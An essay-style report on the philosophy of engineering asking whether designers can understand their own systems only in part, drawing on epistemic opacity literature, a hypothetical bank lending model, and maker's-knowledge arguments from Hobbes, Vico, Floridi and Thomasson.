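# Can engineers understand their own systems only in part?

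## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Engineers design bridges, engines, computer programs and, more recently, artificial neural networks. Whether they can do so without fully understanding the result is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and understanding. People usually assume that they can't, and that whoever built a thing knows how it works and can explain it to others. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) opens with this assumption, saying that people don't typically build a machine without understanding it. Popular beliefs about chatbots fit it too. In a poll reported in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% of respondents thought that an AI system looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. If either were true, whoever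 filled the database or wrote the script would know where the answers came from.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, co-founder and head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that this tends to shock outsiders. The Star's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) reported the remark to general readers. Little had changed by September 2026, when *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that every leading AI laboratory keeps a team to work out what its own AI is doing.

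Some technically informed people reject the admission. In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, Hill, who lectures in computer science at the University of Wyoming, responds to another computer scientist's statement that nobody actually understands how large AI models work. Hill replies that "we know exactly how deep learning works" (deep learning is the method behind these models). In *The Black Box Myth*, the researcher and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) makes much the same claim about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and accuses the industry of pretending not to know. So informed people disagree with each other. Their dispute is partly about AI, but much of it depends on what people mean by "built" and "how it works".

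### Artefacts, engineered systems and designers

On the standard philosophical definition, an artefact is an object that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks this into three conditions. The maker must produce the object intentionally, which leaves out the shavings that fall from a wood-carver's knife. The maker must modify some material, so a stick you pick up and throw for a dog does not qualify. And the object must have a purpose, so if you deliberately tear up a sheet of paper for no particular reason, the scraps are not artefacts.

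The definition of "artefact" leaves some cases unclear. A path made on purpose between the kitchen and the vegetable garden would count, but it is less clear that an identical path counts if people wore it without meaning to. Dan Sperber, an anthropologist by training, concludes from such cases that "artefact" is no use as a theoretical term. Engines and aircraft are clearly artefacts, so the problem matters little here. Software is harder to classify because it is not obvious what material a programmer modifies, though philosophers do propose it as a candidate. It is simplest to count programs and trained models as artefacts and leave objectors to argue otherwise, for instance on the ground that trained models are grown and not built.

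None of the three conditions includes knowing how the object works. The definition descends from Aristotle, who held that a crafted thing originates in the form in its maker's mind, and this may be one reason the ordinary assumption feels so safe. But the form in the maker's mind can leave out much of the detail of the actual object.

*Engineered Systems*, from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines an engineered system as one that people design or adapt to work in an anticipated environment, for one or more intended purposes and within applicable constraints. NIST's *engineered system*, from the US standards agency, uses the same wording. INCOSE defines a system in general as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not. The parts can include people and services, so airlines and hospitals count as systems. This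 report focuses on the narrower class of artefacts with many interacting parts, such as a jet engine, a payroll program or a trained model.

INCOSE notes that a system's required behaviour may come about through influence and self-organisation instead of top-down direction. An MIT OpenCourseWare glossary for engineering-systems students describes a system as having well-defined "although possibly poorly understood" behaviour or purpose. In engineers' usage, then, something can be a system without being fully understood. This usage does not show that designers themselves ever understand their systems poorly.

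Brey (2022), in *Understanding Engineering Design*, defines designing as creating a plan for constructing or realising something, whether the plan is a drawing, a set of instructions or a series of equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, engineering textbooks present this as a series of steps. An engineer or a team turns a client's need into functional requirements, which state what the device must be able to do, then into specifications for the crucial components, and then into a blueprint from which others can manufacture the device. In practice, people return to earlier steps after testing prototypes. Since somebody makes choices at every step, it seems best to define a designer as anyone whose decisions determine what a system is to do or how it is put together.

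On this definition, many makers are not designers. The philosopher Amie Thomasson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that makers have a privileged grasp of the kind of thing they make, but allows that workers on a production line may lack it. These workers physically make the object, but someone else decided what it should be. Suppliers are designers of part of a system. A firm that designs a dialysis machine but buys in the pump is only a user of the pump's internal design. An engineer who takes over the machine ten years later becomes one of its designers when he or she first decides on a change, and may at that point know less about the rest of the machine than a colleague who has retired.

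In *Designing Engineers* (1994), Louis Bucciarelli claims that engineering design is a social process, a point that *Designing like a joint cognitive system* (2021) takes up for software teams. AI development is also shared among different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the released product, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. For example, one company may design a customer-service chatbot around another company's model.

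"The designers do not understand it" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that no single designer understands the whole system, which is probably true of any airliner and is not a cause for alarm. Or it may mean that all the designers together would not fully understand it, even if they pooled their knowledge and consulted their records. Amodei's "we" suggests the second claim, which is much stronger.

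### What people write and what training sets

A traditional program is a list of instructions that people write and a computer carries out. A bank's program might contain an instruction to refuse a loan if the applicant's income is below a certain figure. An engineer can find that instruction, ask its author the reason for the figure, change the figure, and see which applicants now get loans.

A neural network also runs by means of a program that people wrote, but the instructions in that program are mostly repetitive arithmetic, and what comes out depends on the numbers that go into the arithmetic. The network consists of layers of small processing units called nodes or neurons, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each node receives numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a number belonging to that connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple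 fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The numbers w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The extra number b, which shifts the sum up or down, is set in the same way and can be grouped with them. Engineers call all these numbers parameters. The arithmetic at one node is school mathematics, and the difficulty comes from the number of nodes. Connecting one layer of 1,000 nodes to another of 1,000 takes a million weights, and a single modern language model contains hundreds of billions of parameters, according to TechSpot.

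Nobody types the weights in. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that they start out random. Idreos's example is a network for finding tumours in medical images. Developers feed it hundreds of images that they know to contain tumours and hundreds that they know do not. When the network gets an image wrong, a training procedure works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

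new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error grows with that weight)

The procedure then repeats this with more images a great many times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next.

People still decide a lot. They choose the architecture (the number of layers and the pattern of connections), the training objective (the measure of error that training is to reduce) and the rule for reducing that error. They collect the data and remove duplicates and harmful material. After the main training run, they usually train the model further by rewarding outputs they want and penalising others. They also build software around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Salvaggio insists, with reason, that these are design decisions and that a company can disclose them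 whenever it likes.

People do not decide the value of any particular weight, or what job a given group of nodes will do. Bengio and colleagues explain, for example, that the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen that developers are much less able to design the specific behaviours of these models than those of traditional software.

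### Process, structure and behaviour

Someone who claims to know how a system works may mean that they understand how people made it, including which steps they took, in what order and why. They may instead mean that they understand its structure, which is its parts and how those parts interact to produce what the system does. Or they may mean that they understand its behaviour, which is what it will do in which circumstances. A person can understand a system in one of these ways but not another. For centuries, smiths hardened blades by heating the steel and plunging it into water. They had mastered the process and could rely on the behaviour, but they knew nothing of the change in crystal structure that made the blades hard.

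Someone can also know a system's structure without knowing the process that produced it. Bucciarelli, quoted in *You have to go there* (2021), maintains that the social process of designing is "not recoverable from the artifact" or from the documents it leaves behind, so an observer has to go and watch. Developers of neural networks tend to have the opposite problem. They were there for the whole process and may have logged every step, but they don't understand how the resulting structure works. In Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, compared their position to a gardener's: you planted the seed, watered and weeded, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

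Developers can inspect the structure of a network, since they have every weight on disk, but they lack an account of what the weights do in combination. Philosophers of technology call the way a device realises its function its operational principle. The developers of a language model can state this principle in general terms (layers of weighted sums, trained to predict the next word), but they often cannot state the particular one by which their model arrives at a given answer. As for behaviour, the *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, describes how and why such models behave in certain ways as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

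Separating these resolves some of the disagreement. Salvaggio's "We know how LLMs work" is about the process and the general principle. Salvaggio grants that Amodei is accurate about the connections between neurons, and that how a model draws specific correlations from its training data remains opaque. The two disagree more about which facts count as "how it works" than about the facts themselves.

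Hill raises a deeper objection. People feel that they don't understand a network that recognises dogs because they cannot find its node for a wet nose or for fur. Hill asks why a non-human system would pick out the features that humans happen to name. People may not even recognise dogs by the features they cite. If understanding a network means matching its nodes to familiar concepts, then failing to match them shows that the expectation was silly, not that people are ignorant of the network. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that designers do not understand their systems, because they must then say what understanding would be. But it leaves some of a designer's questions open. Hill mentions the spurious associations between subject and background that cause errors in image recognition. A developer who wants to know whether the network would still find the dog if the lawn behind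 it were snow is asking about the network's own workings, and the question doesn't depend on there being a node for noses.

### A trivial question and an interesting one

Taken literally, the answer is yes, because nobody knows the position of every atom in a hammer, and so nobody understands even a hammer completely. The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that building an artefact requires "black boxes all the way down", meaning that every builder relies on processes that he or she did not design and does not understand. For Vogel, this gap between intention and result is part of what it is to construct anything. He may well be right, but a gap found in every artefact does not distinguish a language model from a hammer. Amodei, in the essay from which Salvaggio quotes, calls the AI developers' lack of understanding "essentially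 unprecedented in the history of technology". If Vogel and Amodei are both right, they must be talking about different kinds of ignorance.

The question is whether designers can be ignorant of things that matter to their own purposes. A designer sets success criteria, the conditions under which the artefact counts as working. Ignorance matters when it stops the designer from judging whether the artefact meets these criteria, explaining why it doesn't, or predicting what a change would do. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* says that people cannot repair technology they do not understand when it fails to function as intended. That seems a little too strong, since people mend many things by swapping parts until the fault goes away, but it identifies the right sort of problem.

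Which facts are trivial depends on the situation. A toolmaker whose hammers hold up doesn't need to know the grain of the steel, but may need to if the heads start to chip. Similarly, a single weight in a network almost certainly matters to nobody, but what ten thousand weights do together may matter when the model gives a patient the wrong dose.

Answering yes to the interesting question would require a real case in which the designers of an artefact understand it to some degree. Even after pooling what they know, they would still have to lack knowledge of its structure, or of how that structure produces its behaviour, that is relevant by their own success criteria. It would not be enough for one engineer to be ignorant of a colleague's component, or for a fault to surprise the team if they could trace it in an afternoon.

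The answer could be no for several reasons. Whatever designers don't know about their systems might be either irrelevant to their purposes or something they could learn as soon as they looked. The systems they don't understand might not properly count as their artefacts, in which case the ordinary assumption about builders would still hold but wouldn't apply to those systems. Or Hill's suspicion might hold generally, and there would be nothing further to understand. That a system works well is no argument for a no, since the smiths' blades also worked well. A weaker yes would mean that designers haven't worked out how their system operates, and a stronger one that they couldn't, however long they tried.

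## Opacity to users and opacity to designers

People who think that nobody understands a system often call it opaque. Most philosophers take their definition of the word from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a paper about what computers have changed in science. A scientist who runs a simulation gets from equations to a forecast through a vast number of small calculations that no person ever reads. Humphreys defined two conditions that the scientist might be in ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"):

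- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

A system is opaque to its designers if they haven't worked out how it operates, and essentially opaque to them if they never could.

### The definitions, clause by clause

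Both definitions apply to processes. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that an equation or an algorithm is therefore not opaque in itself, and can be opaque only when something carries it out. In a trained model, both the training and the computation that takes one input to one output are processes that could be opaque, and there may be others.

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. A system can also be opaque to a group. Humphreys holds that no human "or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand most simulations. User opacity is opacity to someone who uses the system, such as a bank's customer. Designer opacity is opacity to everyone who designed the system, even with their knowledge pooled.

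Opacity depends on time because people learn and forget. A program can be opaque to an engineer on Monday, clear by Friday and opaque again ten years later. Humphreys also describes simulations as too fast for people to follow, but Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the real obstacle. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, yet an engineer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

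The definition of essential opacity does not refer to a time, because it depends on what X is and not on what X has learned so far. What it covers depends on the meaning of "impossible". Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, note that if the word meant "logically contradictory", almost nothing would qualify, since a person could check a trillion steps without contradiction. They propose a common-sense reading, in which something is impossible if no human could do it with finite time, space and mental capacity. Checking a trillion steps would be impossible in this sense, since it would take about 32,000 years at one step per second.

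The same example shows that an essentially opaque process needn't contain anything mysterious. A person could check any one of the trillion steps, but nobody could check them all.

### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

The definitions don't explain why an agent lacks the knowledge. Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms identifies three sources of opacity. *What's happening inside the black box?* (Danaher 2016) describes each source and a remedy for it.

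Some opacity is deliberate. Google doesn't publish the details of how it ranks web pages, partly to keep them from competitors and partly to stop people gaming the rankings. Since people create this kind of opacity, they can remove it, for example by repealing the laws that protect the secrets or by appointing auditors to inspect the systems on the public's behalf, much as regulators inspect medicines.

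Opacity also comes from a lack of skill. Even if every company published its source code, most people couldn't read it. Danaher suggests teaching programming in schools, and Burrell suggests training specialist journalists to explain the technology.

The remaining source of opacity is the scale and workings of the algorithm. Burrell, quoted by Creel, describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A trained model may use thousands of properties of its data at once, while a person explaining a decision usually gives three or four reasons. Danaher adds that ordinary code can be similarly opaque when large teams cobble it together from older pieces.

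Secrecy and lack of skill can make a system opaque to individual designers, but only scale can make it opaque to designers as a group. An engineer may have to build around a supplier's sealed component, or may not know enough statistics to follow a colleague's work. These gaps close once all the designers pool what they know, because somebody knows the secret and experts have the missing skill. But if no person can grasp what a million weights do in combination, adding more designers may not help.

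This, too, may be only a lack of skill, though one that everyone shares. People may learn to read the weights of some networks, as they once learned to read hieroglyphs, which is a reason not to assume that the opacity of these networks is essential. Still, a skill that nobody has differs in practice from one that some people have, because nobody can teach it.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when only users don't know what the system does, as when a bank tells you that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons if it wanted to. It is "standard" when the experts don't know either, and "deep" when the experts couldn't possibly know. The line between standard and deep is blurry, since Müller at one point says that standard opacity also concerns what experts can know after research.

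Outsiders can find it hard to tell shallow opacity from the other kinds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists technical opacity, trade secrecy and gaming among the reasons decision-makers commonly give for keeping their systems secret, and argues that they can use these reasons strategically. So when a company tells a customer that nobody understands its model, it may be honestly reporting that the designers don't understand it, or it may be making an excuse for keeping users uninformed.

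### What a skilled designer may still lack

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to study what remains opaque to skilled creators and users. She divides the knowledge they might want into three levels, and a designer may lack any of them.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Someone who writes a program to carry out a known algorithm normally starts with this knowledge but can lose it through kludges, which are local patches that make a program work for no principled reason. Climate models accumulate kludges as scientists add components for ice, clouds or vegetation, and the program may eventually stop following the algorithm in its documentation.

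With automated search, designers may never have functional transparency. In genetic programming, for example, the computer generates a large pool of programs, scores them on a task, and recombines and randomly alters the best ones over many rounds. People can know what class of algorithm the winning program belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. For neural networks, Creel distinguishes the learning algorithm, which the designers know, from the algorithm the network has learned, which they often don't. Humphreys later extended his account to neural networks under the name "representational opacity". As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains, part of this opacity is that the quantities a network computes internally may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

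*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Programmers rely on code that other people wrote, and can be wrong about what it does. A ready-made function may accept their data and return a number without performing the calculation they intended. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about.

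Researchers disagree about whether such gaps are avoidable. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote, blames opacity on poor software engineering and maintains that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates some opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one layer from people who work on another. Both points seem right about individual programmers. But the details a good engineer hides from a colleague are still written down somewhere, so they are rarely opaque to the whole group.

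*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one particular run of a program, including the hardware and data involved. Designers are usually absent from the run, so they often lack this knowledge. For instance, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, a fault nobody could find by reading the program. Creel also treats biased data as a matter of run transparency. Some American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will reflect this, even though the code contains nothing about race.

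The levels are independent. An engineer can trace every multiplication in a small neural network from input to output, which is a kind of structural knowledge, and still not know why the network classifies images as it does.

### One lending model, five people

A bank might train a neural network on the records of 200,000 past loans to estimate the probability that a new borrower will miss three payments within two years, and refuse anyone whose estimate exceeds 10%. An applicant with an estimate of 14% would then get no loan.

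Five people are connected with this decision. The applicant filled in a form. The loan officer sees the estimate and tells the applicant about the refusal. The outside auditor has full access to the bank's files and knows lending and statistics, but can't read code. The programmer wrote the software that sends applications to the network and reports its estimates, but isn't allowed to see the loan records. The model builder chose the data, the architecture and the training objective, and knows the programmer's code. The programmer and the model builder are both designers, but the programmer is only a user of the network itself.

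In the table, "unexplained" means that nobody, at the bank or elsewhere, has worked it out.

| | Purpose of the estimate | Training data | Code | Learned weights | Reason for this refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | Not told | Not told | Not told, and couldn't read it | Not told; their role is unexplained | Not told the estimate or the limit; the rest is unexplained |
| **Loan officer** | Knows | Not told | Not told, and couldn't read it | Not told; their role is unexplained | Knows the estimate and the limit; the rest is unexplained |
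| **Auditor** | Knows | Knows | Has it, but can't read it | Has the numbers; their role is unexplained | Knows the estimate and the limit; the rest is unexplained |
| **Programmer** | Knows | Not told | Knows | Has the numbers; their role is unexplained | Knows the estimate and the limit; the rest is unexplained |
| **Model builder** | Knows | Knows | Knows | Has the numbers; their role is unexplained | Can also test what-if questions; the rest is unexplained |

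When someone hasn't been told something about a system, the remedy is disclosure. The bank could write to the applicant to explain what the estimate is for, what kinds of records went into it, and how far above the limit it was. When someone has the information but can't read it, the remedy is to teach them or hire someone who can. An auditor who can't read the code needs this kind of help, not a second copy.

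Disclosure and training can't help users understand what no one has explained yet. A bank could give a loan applicant every file it has and pay for several years of training, but the applicant would then know only as much as the person who built the model, who doesn't know what the weights do either. They could learn more only through new research.

Some research of this sort exists. Creel describes a method called LIME, which treats the model as a sealed box, feeds it many slight variations on one case, and fits a simple sum to the results. For the refused applicant the sum might look like this:

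estimate ≈ a₀ + a₁ × income + a₂ × existing debt + a₃ × years in current job

The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ indicate how much each item counts for people very similar to this applicant. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) gives a medical example in which LIME shows that sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The model builder could use the method to tell the applicant that debt mattered most, which is useful and which nobody knew before. But the sum approximates the network only for one small group of applicants, and it doesn't explain how the network arrives at its estimates.

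The bank could also replace the network with a short scorecard that anyone can add up. Danaher thinks redesign is the only way to deal with opacity that comes from scale. Switching to a scorecard might well be the best policy for a bank, but it gets rid of the opaque system without explaining it. Burrell, as quoted by DataEthics, concludes that no single tool is enough, and that the right mix of audits, more transparent alternatives and education depends on the application.

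The designers in the table don't always know more than the others. The auditor, who designed nothing, can see that the bank's past loans went mostly to one part of town, and the programmer can't. If somebody mistyped the applicant's income, the applicant may be the only one of the five who could notice. "User" and "designer" describe what people decided, and they are only a rough guide to what people know.

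### Which elements matter?

Somebody chose the table's five columns and left out elements such as the voltage in the bank's processors and the chemistry of its cooling fluid. The choice matters because, on Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to you if you don't know all of its relevant elements. If every element were relevant, nearly every process would be opaque to everybody.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, divide an algorithm into input, procedure and output, and count it as opaque to a person who lacks justification for any one of these. They conclude that the vast majority of the algorithms we deal with every day are opaque to us. That is true of most users, but it doesn't help us decide which of these algorithms should worry anyone. Their test also counts an algorithm as opaque if its output contradicts what a person knows, as when a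 face-recognition network fails to match two photographs that the person knows to be of the same face. The failure may be just an error, and the designers may know exactly why it occurred.

A reader raised a similar complaint in a comment on the philosopher Eric Schliesser's blog post *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026). The reader didn't know how refrigerators, X-ray machines or pasteurised milk worked, and asked whether these were opaque too. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances. Another reader thought the important question was whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes when a system fails. They usually can with a refrigerator, and it doesn't matter that the owner doesn't know how it works.

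Humphreys leaves room for such an answer by saying that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to write down. Durán and Formanek develop this point by taking the relevant elements to be the steps that justify a result, and they argue that these steps vary with the agent. Someone who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may treat it as a single step and ignore what goes on inside. A program that only prints "hello world" is not opaque to a person who knows the hardware that well, even though running it involves a great many physical events.

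This stops the definition from covering everything, but it could now cover too little. If relevance depends on what an agent cares about, a bank could make its model transparent by losing interest in it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, accepts that agents' interests vary and that in many cases no universal standard determines what is relevant.

For designers, the natural standard of relevance is their own success criteria. Suppose the bank wants only to keep defaults below 5%. Then the job of a particular group of weights may not matter, as long as defaults stay down. Durán and Formanek argue that we can be justified in trusting an opaque process because it is reliable. Now suppose the bank also requires that estimates not depend on an applicant's ethnic origin. Then it matters a great deal whether the network uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnic origin,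 even if nobody at the bank is curious about it. People can argue about what the criteria should be, but once they have settled them, what counts as relevant no longer depends on taste.

Even once it is settled what counts as relevant, the definition only classes a process as opaque or not opaque to an agent. It treats the model builder, who lacks one or two things, like the applicant, who lacks nearly everything. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that one could define partial and full opacity, but leaves the task to the reader. San Pedro takes up the suggestion and argues that opacity comes in degrees, which differ between agents and can change as an agent learns. If a process is essentially opaque to an agent, some opacity will always remain, but the agent may be able to reduce it a lot.

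### Is the agent always to blame?

Philosophers usually explain opacity by an agent's lack of skill, failure to follow good practice, or limited nature. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that these limitations can't explain some opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it neither arises from them nor changes when they do. Alvarado calls such opacity agent-neutral or agent-independent.

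Software with many branches seems to offer an example. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that the number of possible paths through such software limits the usual methods of correcting errors. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches in sequence has 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that had tested a billion billion paths every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. A cleverer engineer or a faster computer would make almost no difference, so the opacity can seem to be a property of the program.

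The best reply, which draws on Greif, is that essential opacity depends on the agent as well as the process. A process is essentially opaque to an agent that has no realistic way of overcoming its own limits, and some limits are common to all agents. If nobody can lift a boulder, its weight explains why everyone fails, and strength training won't help, but "too heavy" still means too heavy for the people lifting it. On this view, Alvarado is right that the explanation sometimes lies in the process and that improving the agent is then the wrong remedy, but this doesn't justify dropping the agent from the definition.

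A large number of paths may also not be enough to make a program opaque. Durán and Formanek point out that mathematicians prove truths about infinitely many numbers without inspecting each one, for example by induction. An engineer may likewise be able to prove something about all of a program's paths at once. The number of paths makes the program opaque only if the engineer's purpose requires knowing them one by one. Whether an engineer can work out a program's behaviour from its code is a further problem.

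If some opacity does come mainly from the process, designers are subject to it too. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) contrasts opacity that arises only for some users of an algorithm with opacity from the complexity of the computation, which "affects all users equally". "Equally" is too strong for the lending model, because its builder can at least run experiments, but having built the network doesn't make its weights any easier to read.

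### Opacity before computers

Schliesser's *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* suggests that this kind of opacity is much older than computing. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that the number of people who contribute to an ordinary labourer's few possessions "exceeds all computation". Nobody can follow all the steps that produce these goods. William Paley used the same phrase in 1802 about the contrivances of nature, whose hidden mechanisms were too numerous and varied for anyone to survey.

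Division of labour doesn't always have this effect. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables by giving each human computer a small part of the arithmetic. The computers didn't need to understand the whole, but a master mathematician could in principle check every step. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. Schliesser thinks the example helps to explain why opacity wasn't a central concern in computing from the start, since the pioneers had in mind a process that someone overseeing it could understand, even if whoever carried out each step didn't.

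Humphreys granted that there are parallels with divided labour in science, where no one person understands all of a group's work, but insisted that the sources of opacity in computing are "very different". The lending model supports him. Prony's computers each lacked what somebody else had, so the opacity disappeared for anyone who put the pieces together, whereas the lending model remains opaque to its builder, who already has all the pieces.

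D. S. Battistoli, a reader of Schliesser's 2026 post, made much the same point by comparing models with governments. A ruler puzzled by a bureaucratic decision can send an auditor to ask the officials what they did. As far as Battistoli knows, no auditor could do this for a large language model, however long the investigation took. Schliesser agreed with most of this. He had written that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind such a model's output in real time, and perhaps not afterwards either. But he did not rule out that later methods might make those steps easier to audit, in which case the models are opaque to their designers now but not essentially opaque.

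## Does making a thing give knowledge of it?

If making a thing were enough to know it, no system could be opaque to its designers. The model builder at the bank would either understand the network or not count as its builder. Philosophers use the term *maker's knowledge* for what a person supposedly knows about a thing from having made it. The idea that making gives knowledge has had serious defenders for centuries, and they had better reasons than the hunch that builders know best.

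### Hobbes, Vico and a cup of coffee

Thomas Hobbes gave one such reason in 1656, in the dedication to a set of lessons for professors of mathematics. He wanted to separate the fields in which people can strictly prove things from those in which they can't. His test, which Gauthier quotes in *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction*, is that people can prove things in a field if "the construction of the subject whereof is in the power of the artist himself". Whoever gives the proof then "does no more but deduce the consequences of his own operation".

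You can draw a circle, for example, by fixing one end of a line and swinging the other end round. You know why every point on the circle is equally far from the centre, because you kept the line the same length. Hobbes thought we can know politics in the same way, since people make states by their own agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science*, he regarded his political philosophy as a science capable of demonstration. Adams, in *Hobbes's Laws of Nature in Leviathan as a Synthetic Demonstration*, argues that the laws of nature in Hobbes's political theory play the same role as the component parts of a geometrical figure. Physics is different because people didn't make the things it studies, such as the tides, so they have to reason backwards from what they observe to causes that might have produced it.

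In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico put the idea more boldly when he wrote that "the true and the made are interchangeable". According to *The New Science of Giambattista Vico*, he was arguing against René Descartes, who valued mathematics for truths that don't depend on people and thought little of history. Vico replied that people can know both mathematics and history because they made them, and that only God, who made nature, knows it fully.

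The claim that only the maker can fully know a thing is easily confused with the claim that the maker always does. Only the second claim rules out designer opacity, and Vico's word "interchangeable" seems to imply it. But geometry is a favorable example for him, because a circle contains only what the geometer put into it, whereas a bridge contains steel, which rusts whether or not the engineer thought of rust. Even in mathematics, people may take a long time to deduce the consequences of their own operations. Euclid defined the prime numbers around 300 BC, and mathematicians first proved how quickly they thin out in 1896. History supports the second claim even less. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, points out that a recession depends entirely on what people think and do about money, yet a society can be in one without anybody having the idea of a recession.

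Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, makes a more modest claim, which is easier to defend. Alice puts two spoons of sugar into Bob's coffee while he is out of the room. Bob has to taste the coffee or ask to find out that it is sweetened. Alice doesn't need to do either, because she made it true. In Floridi's other example, Alice moves her king's pawn two squares, and Bob watches and then tells Carol, who is next door. All three then have the same information, but Alice can account for it by what she did, Bob by what he saw, and Carol only by what Bob told her.

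Philosophers usually divide knowledge into *a priori*, which people can have before experiencing the facts, and *a posteriori*, which they get from experience. Alice's knowledge doesn't fit well in either category, since she learned about the coffee by changing it. Floridi calls it *ab anteriori*. A truth about a system is ab anteriori if someone can know it by acting on the system to make it true. Alice could also play chess by post and know where the pawn stood on Bob's board without seeing it.

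Maker's knowledge exists, but it covers less than Vico hoped. Floridi assumes from the outset that Alice succeeds, and he picks systems whose states are simple and fully under her control. But by stirring in the sugar, she also gave the coffee an exact temperature, which she doesn't know. A later move in the game might, without her noticing, make it true that Bob can take her queen in six moves. Making a fact true gives Alice knowledge of it only if she planned it. In Floridi's analysis, she starts from a blueprint, such as a strategy for the opening, and the new state of the board fits it. The builder of the bank's model had a plan for the training procedure and the level of defaults. By training the network, the builder also made it true that it would refuse a particular applicant, which nobody had planned.

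### Thomasson's argument

How much must a maker have planned? Thomasson's argument supplies a minimum. It concerns kinds of artefact, such as cups or toasters, and K stands for any such kind:

1. A thing is a K only if it results from someone's intention to make a K.
2. Nobody can intend to make a K without a substantive concept of what a K is.
3. The thing is a K only if it largely fits that concept.
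4. So if there are any Ks, somebody has a largely correct concept of them, and the makers of Ks can't be massively wrong about what Ks are.

The need for an intention follows from the standard definition of an artefact. To show that the intention requires a concept, Thomasson imagines asking someone what she is making. The maker says it is a whitzool and, when asked what that is, replies, "One of these." Thomasson concludes that, unless the maker is joking, she is probably not making any kind of thing and is just "messing around". A maker doesn't need a complete plan at the start, and an idea can take shape while she is messing around. But at some stage she must form an idea of what would count as success, or there is nothing to judge the product by. Pointing at existing examples is no substitute for that idea. You can turn a penny into a chess pawn by deciding to use it as one, but only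 if you know the rules of chess.

Thomasson argues that a product must fit its maker's concept, and gives the example of a potter trying to make a cup. If the clay flies off the wheel, the potter hasn't made a cup, but if it ends up roughly cup-shaped and leaks, the potter has made a bad one. Thomasson therefore requires only that the intention be "largely" successful. She also allows kinds of artifact to change over time. Hotel keys, for example, are now plastic cards, unlike the keys a Victorian locksmith made. For loosely defined kinds, then, a maker's concept only has to match that of some earlier makers fairly well.

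Everybody could be wrong about the nature of a natural kind such as gold, because that nature doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. But there would be no toasters if nobody had any idea what a toaster was. An inventor is in an especially strong position to know what the invention is. Koslicki's *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (2023) quotes a 2007 chapter in which Thomasson describes the inventor as "delineating a new kind by establishing success criteria for her activity". Koslicki compares such an inventor to parents naming their child, who can't get the name wrong.

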